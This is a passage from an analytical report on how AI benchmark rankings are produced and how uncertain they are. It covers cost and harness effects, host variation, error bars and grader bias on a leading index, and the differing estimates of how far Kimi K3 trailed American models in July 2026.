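At equal cost, Claude Opus 5.5 would probably lose its lead. Going from $0.98 to $10.04 takes about 3.4 doublings in cost, so if each doubling raises its score by the same amount, each adds nearly 7 points. At GPT-6 Astra's cost of $6.24, Opus would then score about 53, 4 points less than Astra. At GPT-6.1 Sol's cost of $1.27, it would score about 38, 17 points less than Sol. These estimates are rough, and Opus would do somewhat better at both costs if extra effort brings smaller gains near the top, as seems likely.

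If models were ranked at equal cost, a Chinese model could come out ahead only below about a dollar per task. At $1.27 per task, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 9 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's listed score of 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 at max effort, less than Claude Opus 5.5 scored at low effort for $0.98 per task.

Price is an imperfect measure of resources. It includes the seller's profit margin, it can change overnight, and for an open-weight model, it varies by hosting company. CAISI's token budgets avoid these problems, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.

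### Harnesses and SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's own harness, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported.

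Evaluators use different numbers of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI ran only 477 for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties, and CAISI uses 489. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 67%. Scores also depend on the software interface used to connect to the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on this benchmark when evaluators use its newer interface instead of the standard one. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

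Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, and recommends products such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. It also found that the harness matters most for weaker models. A shared harness that works badly may therefore widen the gap between two models, because it lowers the weaker model's score more.

Research on smaller models suggests that prompt wording can change whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked six open-weight models about molecules and gave them software tools that returned the right answer. On one question, the Chinese model Qwen3-8B used the tool and answered correctly under four of five prompt wordings. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of space and got the answer wrong.

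To measure how wording affects a comparison, the researchers calculated

spread = largest value of (A − B) − smallest value of (A − B),

where A and B are two models' accuracies under the same wording, and the largest and smallest values are taken over five wordings. The median spread was 17 points when the models had to call the tools themselves and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. The wording mostly changed whether a model used the tool, not whether it understood the result.

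The spread also depended on the harness. In the main experiment, models called a tool by writing a line of plain text. When three of the model families could use their built-in tool-calling formats instead, the researchers no longer detected extra sensitivity on the molecule questions, although some remained on other tasks. These models are much weaker than frontier models, so the numbers may not carry over, but a harness that doesn't use a model's built-in format could put it at a disadvantage.

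### The same weights on different computers

An open-weight model can also score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI tested five such models, four of them Chinese, on GPQA Diamond through a range of hosts, and every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts were too busy and rejected requests. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, sometimes because they allowed less text than they advertised. On Amazon's service, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort settings because the chosen setting never reached the model.

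Epoch AI calls the host the biggest source of variation in the results, especially for open models. Its experiment probably exaggerates the effect on published rankings, because Epoch AI marked a question wrong after a few failed requests, whereas it normally makes sure that no such errors remain in its public results. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results with persistent faults. Cut-off answers are harder to catch, because the request appears to have succeeded.

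Hosting problems were worse for newer models. Hosts ran GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators want to publish results as soon as a model comes out, when hosts are most likely to have faults, so a Chinese open-weight model could look weaker in its first weeks than it is. Closed American models largely avoid the problem because their developers or a few cloud partners run them. Epoch AI's index reduces the risk by taking the best score across hosts and effort settings.

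Hosts may also reduce a model's numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed but rounds the parameter's value. The loss of accuracy is usually small. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated their tests of three 8-bit models at 16 bits, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points in 59 of 60 comparisons and by 6 points in the other. The compressed version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI ran was 8-bit, apparently like Z.ai's own, so the rounding was part of the product CAISI was assessing.

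CAISI checked for such faults by reproducing the developer's published scores. GPQA Diamond is a reasonable test for this, because Epoch AI found that most developers' published scores on it agree closely with its own. But a match can't rule out a loss of two or three points, since CAISI's GPQA score for GLM-5.2 has a standard error of 2 points.

When two published scores for the same model differ, the difference alone doesn't show which score is wrong. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

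### Tests in Chinese

Artificial Analysis has a mostly English main index and tests models in other languages in a separate Multilingual Index, which has about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including Chinese. Chinese models might do better on rankings made in China than on the main index, but the available results give only limited support for this.

American models have come first even on recent Chinese-run rankings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led a January 2026 ranking reposted in Jishuzhan's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年*. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max were in the top ten, and leading Chinese models beat GPT-5.2 on several measures of tool use. For May, *2026 AI Large Language Model Providers* (2026) lists four American models at the top of SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language evaluation, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and ByteDance's Doubao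 Seed 2.0 Pro. That page is weak evidence because it is an anonymous blog post with no supporting data.

The University of Hong Kong's business school published two more detailed rankings in 2025, both based on questions in Chinese. In a general test of reasoning, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first and GPT-5 second. The scores were close together and near the maximum. On basic logic, OpenAI's o3 scored 97 points, Doubao 96, GPT-5 94 and DeepSeek-R1 92.

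The other ranking used much harder problems, like those in academic olympiads. HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* combined marks for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method into one weighted score. American models took the top six places. GPT-5 in its thinking mode led with 48 points, and the best Chinese models, Qwen3 and Step R1-V-Mini, had 28.

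Both tests were in Chinese, so language can't explain why a Chinese model led one and trailed by 20 points on the other. The difficulty of the questions is a more likely reason. To measure the effect of language, the tests would have had to give models the same questions in Chinese and English. The setting also affected the order. GPT-5 came second on the general test in automatic mode, in which the system decides how much to reason, but in the same mode it scored only 22 on the olympiad problems, below several Chinese models.

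## A one-point lead: how large the error in an index score is

At the end of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra came second with 57, both at max effort. If the lead is real, Opus should stay ahead when the evaluator runs the tests again, uses other questions of the same kind, changes the grader or adjusts the weights a little. The published scores are whole numbers, so the lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points.

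### Running the test again and drawing other questions

A model's score contains two kinds of chance error. The first comes from randomness in the model's answers. A model might solve a physics problem on three out of five attempts, and on a different number of the next five. The second comes from the choice of questions. The index includes 40 physics problems, and Astra might have scored higher on another 40 of the same kind.

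Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. (Miller works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Let x be a model's long-run success rate on an item. With n items and K repeats of each,

variance of the score = [Var(x) + (average run variance) / K] / n.

Var(x) measures how much the success rate varies between items, and the run variance measures how much the results on a single item vary between runs. Repeating each item reduces only the run variance term, while adding items reduces both terms.

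In one of Miller's examples, the success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6. Using two runs instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and using four reduces it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Three runs, the number Artificial Analysis uses on its coding and terminal tests, would reduce the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) by about a quarter.

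Repeating a test may do little to reduce the error in a model's score. In Epoch AI's results for GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A single run of the test's 198 questions would have had a standard error of about 3.5 points. Treating all 3,168 answers as separate questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is far too small.

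Even though every model takes the same test, the choice of questions can affect which one scores higher. This doesn't matter if we only want to know which model does better on these particular questions. But people use the index to judge how models will do on other work, and a model may score higher than it would have on a different set of questions because the test happens to include more that it can answer.

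A better objection is that nobody drew the questions at random. The 40 physics problems, for example, are those left after Artificial Analysis removed the easy ones. The formula can't account for this selection, because it estimates how much the score would vary between sets of questions put together in the same way.

### The error in Opus's score

If each item is simply right or wrong, a model that solves a share p of n items has a standard error of

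SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a weighted index, the errors combine as

SE of the index = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + …),

provided that the errors on different tests are independent. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

The table applies these formulas to Claude Opus 5.5, using the weights and item counts in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out AA-Briefcase, which produces a rating instead of a percentage.

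| Test | Items | Opus's score | Standard error | Weight | Error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 59% | 5.9 | 15% | 0.88 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 61% | 7.7 | 10% | 0.77 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4.3 | 15% | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 60% (assumed) | 6.0 | 10% | 0.60 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 30% (assumed) | 4.6 | 5% | 0.23 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
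| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 50% (assumed) | 0.9 | 15% | 0.14 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 70% (assumed) | 1.8 | 5% | 0.09 |
| **Combined** | | | | | **1.5** |

Opus's score is therefore 58 ± 3 at the 95% level. About 96% of the variance comes from the first four tests, which have only 308 items in total, and almost none comes from the 4,000 questions in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience.

The four assumed scores have little effect on the estimated error, because √(p(1 − p)) changes by less than a tenth between 30% and 70%. Two other simplifications make the error look larger than it is. The calculation treats each FrontierCode item as either solved or failed, but FrontierCode gives partial credit, which makes scores vary less. The calculation also ignores the repeats, as if Opus either always solved an item or always failed it.

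In September, Artificial Analysis estimated a much smaller margin for version 4.2 of the index, a 95% interval of less than ±1%. It based this on running certain models more than ten times on every test in the index. Repeats measure only the first kind of error, so the interval shows where the score should fall if the company runs the same questions again, but doesn't account for the choice of questions.

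We can combine the two estimates by assuming that reruns alone give a margin of ±1 index point on version 5, and that the two kinds of error are in the same proportion on every test. The total margin then falls between the results of two simpler assumptions.

| Assumption | Standard error of the index | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The model always solves or always fails each item | 1.5 | ± 2.9 |
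| Reruns alone give a margin of ± 1 point | 1.3 | ± 2.5 |
| Success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1.1 | ± 2.2 |

The rest of this section uses 1.5, the most cautious of the three figures. Using 1.1 instead would not change any of its conclusions about the one-point lead.

### Related questions and small tests

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Some tests ask several questions about one text, and a model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between answers to questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%.

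AA-Briefcase is the test in the index most exposed to this problem. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated business projects, and the tasks within a project share files and context. A model that suits one project could gain on more than 20 tasks at once. Four projects are also too few to show reliably how much results differ between them.

Error in the AA-Briefcase rating probably has a modest effect on the index. Artificial Analysis charts these ratings with 95% intervals on its model page, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. If the rating's standard error were 40 points, or 0.3 index points, the error of the whole index would still be about 1.5 points. If the rating's standard error were 100 points, the index error would rise to 1.7.

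The formula also understates the error on small tests when scores are close to 0% or 100%. In CAISI's July assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on one of the mathematics tests. The formula gives an error of zero because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1, but a model that solves 30 problems out of 30 could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. This doesn't affect the index's small tests for now, because the leading models score well below 100% on all of them.

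### Comparing two models on the same items

It is tempting to compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This is often too cautious. Models tend to find the same items hard, so an unlucky set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Miller gives the formula

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. It is 0 if one model's results reveal nothing about the other's.

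Suppose two models take a test with 400 items. Model A solves 240 and model B solves 220. They share 200 solved items, so A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 20. The separate scores are 60% ± 4.8 points and 55% ± 4.9 points, and the intervals overlap. But the two models' results are correlated across items (r = 0.7), which narrows the margin on the 5-point difference to ± 3.8 points, so A is ahead by more than chance would easily explain. Ignoring the pairing would have given a margin of ± 6.8 points.

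The same thing may have happened with real results. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists scores on APEX-Agents, the company's test of professional work. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% ± 3.9 and Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1. If these are 95% margins, the 4.6-point difference is within the error when the two models' results are uncorrelated, but outside it when their correlation is above about 0.34. If they are single standard errors, which Epoch AI shows on its main benchmark chart, the difference is within the 95% margin even at a correlation of 0.5.

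For two index scores that each have a standard error of 1.5, the correlation has these effects.

| Correlation between the models | 95% margin on the difference | Chance that two equally good models differ by a point or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 4.2 | 64% |
| 0.5 | ± 2.9 | 50% |
| 0.8 | ± 1.9 | 29% |

At a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses in several examples, two equally good models would differ by 1.2 points on average, which is more than Opus's lead over Astra.

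The correlation would have to be about 0.94 for a one-point lead to be significant at the 95% level. That may be impossible, because the randomness in one model's run is independent of the randomness in the other's. If reruns alone give each score a margin of ±1, the difference has a margin of at least ±1.4, even if exactly the same items are hard for both models.

The lead is still weak evidence that Opus is better on this mix of tests. With a correlation of 0.5, someone with no other information about the models could put the chance at about 75%.

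Miller calculates that, under typical assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Only two tests in the index, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, are that large. Artificial Analysis would need roughly 18 times as many items on each test to detect a one-point difference in the index equally reliably. CritPt would grow from 40 problems to about 700, and FrontierCode from 132 tasks to more than 2,300.

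### Where Opus and Astra differ

Artificial Analysis published scores for both models on four of the nine tests. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 and ignores the repeats.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus's lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | +4 | ± 8.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | −4 | ± 11.4 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 72% (high effort) | −11 | ± 14.5 |
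| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | +4 | ± 2.9 |

Only the difference on HLE-Diamond is larger than its margin. It comes entirely from the 500 questions that test knowledge, on which Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. On the 500 that test reasoning, both scored 78%. So there is fairly good evidence that Opus is better at the knowledge questions in this test, but that advantage is worth only 0.4 index points.

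The 4-point differences on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science look just as large but are much less certain, because they correspond to about five coding tasks and three science tasks. Even the 11-point difference on CritPt is between four and five problems.

Counting how many tests each model wins can therefore mislead. In Miller's example of two invented models, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three tests, but both differences could be chance. The only clear result is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third test, which has 5,000 questions.

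### Moving the weights

The order of the two models also depends on the weights, and more questions can't remove that dependence. Suppose Artificial Analysis moved ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt, so that coding in real software projects counted for 5% and physics for 20%. Using the scores in the table, Opus's lead would change by

10% × (−11 − 4) = −1.5 points,

and Astra would be ahead by half a point.

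However, this calculation mixes effort settings. Astra's index score of 57 is for max effort, while its 72% on CritPt is for high effort. If A is Astra's CritPt score in percent at max effort, Opus's lead after the change would be

1 + 0.1 × (57 − A).

The order reverses only if Astra's score, A, is above 67%. That is plausible, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69% at max effort, but the published figures don't settle it. Rounding also makes the 67% threshold uncertain: it would be 62% if Opus's lead before the change were 0.5 points, and 72% if the lead were 1.5 points.

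Other changes would help Opus. Moving ten percentage points of weight from Terminal-Bench-Science to HLE-Diamond would increase its lead to 1.8 points. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, so a one-point lead partly reflects how much the company values each kind of work.

Past versions of the index show the same sensitivity. The October revision cut Opus's lead over Astra from 5 points to 1, but it opened a gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Those two had tied at 53 on version 4.3 in September, according to the newsletter The Code, which reposted the company's results. On version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored no higher than 55.

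Epoch AI's index also ranks models differently by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### Errors in grading

Language models do at least part of the grading on tests that make up 60% of the index. Suppose a grader marks a share a of the right answers as wrong and a share b of the wrong answers as right. A model that truly solves a share p of the items then gets a score of

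p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If the grader's error rates, a and b, are the same for two models, the grader shrinks the gap between them by a factor of 1 − a − b but doesn't change their order. With both rates at 5%, a true gap of 4 points would appear as 3.6. The order can change if the grader grades one model's answers more harshly, for example because of their formatting. Adding test items doesn't reduce this error, because the grader makes the same mistake on the new ones.

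According to Artificial Analysis, a single OpenAI model judges each of four tests, FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index. In a comparison between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, an average bias of just over 2 percentage points on those tests would shift the gap by one index point. If the judges favour their own company's models, Opus's true lead is larger than the index shows. There is little room for favouritism on HLE-Diamond, where the judge only checks whether an answer matches the key, and FrontierCode also uses automatic tests.

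The choice of grader can affect a model's index score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for three tests with one newer model, chosen for its agreement with human judgement. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The same update changed the data and grader of a banking test, so the new grader on the three tests may not explain the whole gain.

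The second update was the November regrading of CritPt. By the middle of that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Opus at 59 and Astra still at 57. In whole numbers, Opus's lead had grown from one point to two, although neither model was new. The regrading may have caused the change.

### Rank intervals and the luck of the leader

Arena gives each model on its board a range of possible ranks, and we can do the same for this index. With a margin of ± 2.9 points on each difference, Astra could rank anywhere from first to third or lower, because GPT-6.1 Sol is only 2 points behind it. Opus could rank first or second. It might also rank lower, because its 3-point lead over Sol could be less than 2.9 points before rounding. Arena's method would be more cautious, because it checks whether two models' separate intervals overlap, and intervals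 of ± 2.9 overlap unless the scores are almost 6 points apart.

A table of ten models contains 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, about two pairs would still differ by more than their 95% margins. A simple correction that keeps the risk of even one such false difference at 5% raises the margin from ± 2.9 to ± 4.9.

First place is also subject to the winner's curse. If five models are equally good, and their scores each have a standard error of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the highest score will on average be about 1.2 points above the group's mean and 0.7 points ahead of second place. So a table of equally good models would usually seem to have a winner, and that model's score would tend to fall on a new set of questions.

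The 12-point gap between Opus and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for these errors to explain. Kimi's score has about the same standard error as Opus's, so at a correlation of 0.5 the gap is 12 ± 2.9. With no correlation and the correction for 45 comparisons, the margin is ± 6.9. If related questions doubled both standard errors, the uncorrected margin with no correlation would be ± 8.3. Luck in reaching the top could account for a point or so of the gap, though it may also have raised the score of Kimi, the leader among open-weight models. To produce the gap, biased grading would have to favour Opus by an average of 20 percentage points across all the tests that use a language model as a judge.

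Changing the kind of test has a larger effect than any of these. If version 4.3.2 had a similar error, the earlier 3-point gap would be close to the most that chance can explain. The October revision widened the gap by 9 points, about three times the 95% margin of error from drawing new questions of the same kind.

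## One model, several verdicts: Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, who thought the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The blogger scaling01 calculated a lag of a month and a half on one index and about five months on another. A week after the release, British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind at hacking. The model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the tests and from how people converted scores into a gap.

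### Moonshot's 35 results

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, lists 35 results. The table counts those on which K3 scored higher than each American rival.

| Type of test | Results | K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 | K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 beats Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
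| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **35** | **30** | **19** | **12** |

At the time, Opus 4.8 had been out for seven weeks, Fable 5 for five weeks and Sol for one week. Taken alone, the table suggests that K3 had overtaken Anthropic's previous flagship and matched OpenAI's newest model.

Moonshot chose the tests, however, and scaling01 points out that the list includes no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics, and none on very long documents. Vision and agent tasks account for 24 of the 35 results. Five tests appear twice, once with tools and once without, and three are Moonshot's own.

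Win counts also give a tiny lead the same weight as a large one. K3 beat Sol by 0.2 points or less on three tests. If Sol had won those three, it would have had 17 wins and K3 16.

The harness could have favoured K3 too. On most of the coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own product, Kimi Code, while the rivals' scores came from runs in other products or from public leaderboards. The choice of harness made almost no difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in the leaderboard's standard harness. Moonshot gives no such comparison for most of the other tests.

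Moonshot was more modest than the headlines. It wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, and listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" among the model's limitations.

### What other testers found

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points and third place on its index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. The previous leader among open-weight models, GLM-5.2, had 51. K3 came first with 53% on AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across business apps. It answered 46% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined, rose from 39% to 51%.

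K3 soon lost third place. Moonshot's technical report, released with the model's weights, ranked it fourth, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. This is probably because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. K3's score also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*, a later page on the model, gives it 44 points on a newer version of the index.

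These are K3's results elsewhere, from best to worst relative to American models.

| Measurement | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding board | 1679 | Claude Fable 5: 1631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1618 |
| AA-Briefcase, office projects | 1543 | Claude Fable 5: 1574; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1501 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September data | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5; GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 |
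| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% for some models |
| ExploitBench, hacking | 32.2% | average of 76.2% for leading models |

The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives the Arena and FrontierMath figures side by side. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's frontend coding leaderboard. Its 48-point lead over Fable 5 means it should win about 57% of the votes between the two.

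K3's FrontierMath score is less than half that of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, but that can't explain Anthropic's results. According to scaling01, K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and notes that the study's report doesn't name the American models. But in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 38.1% on the same benchmark. The comparison with K3 is rough, because GLM-5.2's own score differed by 3 points between the two studies. Still, Opus 4.8 was probably better than K3 at this task, which Moonshot left out of its own 35 tests, where K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30.

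Contamination can't easily explain K3's good results on office work, because K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, which is private. K3 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so in its case the type of task mattered more than whether the questions were secret.

### Turning the scores into months

The usual measure is the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the American model that K3 matches:

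backward-looking lag = follower's release date − date when the leader's side first reached the follower's score.

The forward-looking lag is the time the follower needs to match the present leader:

forward-looking lag = date when the follower's side reaches the leader's score − leader's release date.

The backward-looking lag uses only models that already exist. The forward-looking lag behind a current leader is a forecast.

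scaling01 measured K3's backward-looking lag in two ways, from its nearest neighbours on the frontier and from trend lines.

| Index | Between neighbouring models | Between fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months, best estimate 1.5 | 2.9 months |
| Epoch, preliminary score of 155.5 | 4.4–5.3 months, best estimate 5.3 | 6.1 months |

The models next to K3 on the Artificial Analysis index were Fable 5, released 37 days before it, and Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it. The range of 1.2 to 1.6 months comes entirely from those two gaps. On Epoch's index, the models next to K3 were GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February.

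The trend lines give longer lags because they include earlier Chinese models, which were further behind. One strong release moves the line only a little, which keeps the estimate stable if K3 was a lucky exception but makes it slow to reflect a lasting change of pace. scaling01 reported both figures in order to be fair to K3.

Epoch AI put K3 at 157.3 in its September data, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. This is 1.8 points above the preliminary score but still between the scores of the same two models, so the estimated lag is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's trend line for the American frontier passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of five months. The ends of the interval give lags of about three and seven months.

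The five-month lag is longer than the roughly four months implied by K3's 5-point gap to Fable 5, because the trend line had risen almost a point above Fable 5 by mid-July.

### Why one index gives 1.5 months and the other five

The two indexes place K3 itself at about the same level. Artificial Analysis called it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which have 157.7 and 158.7 points on Epoch's index, both within 1.5 points of K3.

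The lags differ so much because small differences in ranking can change which release date counts. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored slightly higher than both models, so its nearest match was Opus 4.8, from late May. If K3 had scored just below GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April, its lag would have been at least 2.8 months.

On Epoch's index, OpenAI had passed K3's level in March with GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.4. Without OpenAI's Pro models, K3 would fall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its lag would be 2.8 to 4.4 months instead of 4.4 to 5.3. Including the Pro models is useful for comparing what American companies could do by that date, but less suited to comparing what customers used, since many would have used the standard version.

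"A matter of weeks" was a fair reading of the Artificial Analysis scores, but that estimate is fragile. About five months is better supported, because the figure hardly changes between Epoch AI's preliminary and later scores, or between the neighbour method and Epoch AI's American trend line.

### Looking forward

If both sides improve in a straight line, the two lags have a simple relationship. Let G be the gap in points on a given day. Then

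backward-looking lag = G / leader's rate of improvement,

forward-looking lag = G / follower's rate of improvement.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve equally fast. K3 was 6 points below the American trend line on the day it came out. That line rises by 14 points a year, while the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year from DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to K3. At those rates, the backward-looking lag is about five months and the forward-looking lag is about six.

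The difference can be much larger. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was a two-week-old version of Qwen3. American models had reached Qwen3's score between late March and mid-April, so its backward-looking lag was under four months. But no Chinese model reached GPT-5's score until GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months later. The best Chinese score had risen by only 6 points in the meantime. Someone who heard in August 2025 that China was "four months behind" and expected it to match GPT-5 by December would have been four months too early.

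scaling01 also made a forecast for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April but not released to the public. The Chinese trend line would reach its estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months.

Longer forecasts depend heavily on the index. scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models never cross on Epoch's index, but on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. Both forecasts extend trends well beyond the data, and they can't both be right about which side is improving faster in general.

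### Models that outsiders couldn't use

RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, noted that the rankings K3 did well on left out Mythos. scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index to estimate that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index itself, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166.

Including Mythos Preview wouldn't change K3's backward-looking lag, because publicly released American models had already passed K3's level in March, before Mythos Preview was announced. It would change which model led from April until GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and therefore the starting date for the forward-looking lag.

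Companies also finish models before announcing them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from internal use instead of release lengthens the lag only if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do. scaling01 thinks they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add a month to the lag.

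K3's release date was also unclear. Customers could use it through Moonshot's service from 16 July, but Moonshot released the weights later. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Lambert and Brand recorded between those two events, Lambert said the model's size could mean another month before others could adapt it and use it at scale. For a company that wants to run K3 on its own computers, that month would be part of the lag.

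### Which claims depend on the weights

Moonshot's table gives scores for both K3 and GLM-5.2 on 19 tests. K3 is ahead on all of them, so no weighting of those tests could put GLM-5.2 ahead. The Artificial Analysis index, Epoch's index and ExploitBench also put K3 ahead. Some of the 19 leads are small enough to be chance, but the claim that K3 is better than GLM-5.2 is about as safe as a general claim about two models can be.

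K3 wins some tests and loses others against each of the three American models, so those comparisons depend on how the tests are weighted. The figures below, calculated from the table, show how much the weights matter. They leave out the two tests that use Elo-type ratings and give equal weight to every test within the group K3 won and within the group it lost.

| Rival | K3's average lead | What would reverse the order |
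|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.7 points | Raising the tests K3 lost from 15% of the weight to 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.3 points | Raising the tests K3 lost from 41% to 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | −1.9 points | Raising the tests K3 won from 36% to 70% |

Considerable reweighting would not change any of the three orders. Even K3's 1.3-point lead over Sol isn't especially sensitive to the weights, because its wins over Sol were larger on average than its losses.

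A different set of tests can still reverse these rankings. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Moonshot itself all consider Sol the stronger model, although K3 has the higher average in Moonshot's table. Trying many weightings of one list of tests can therefore give false reassurance, because no weighting can account for a skill that the list doesn't cover.

### One number or a profile

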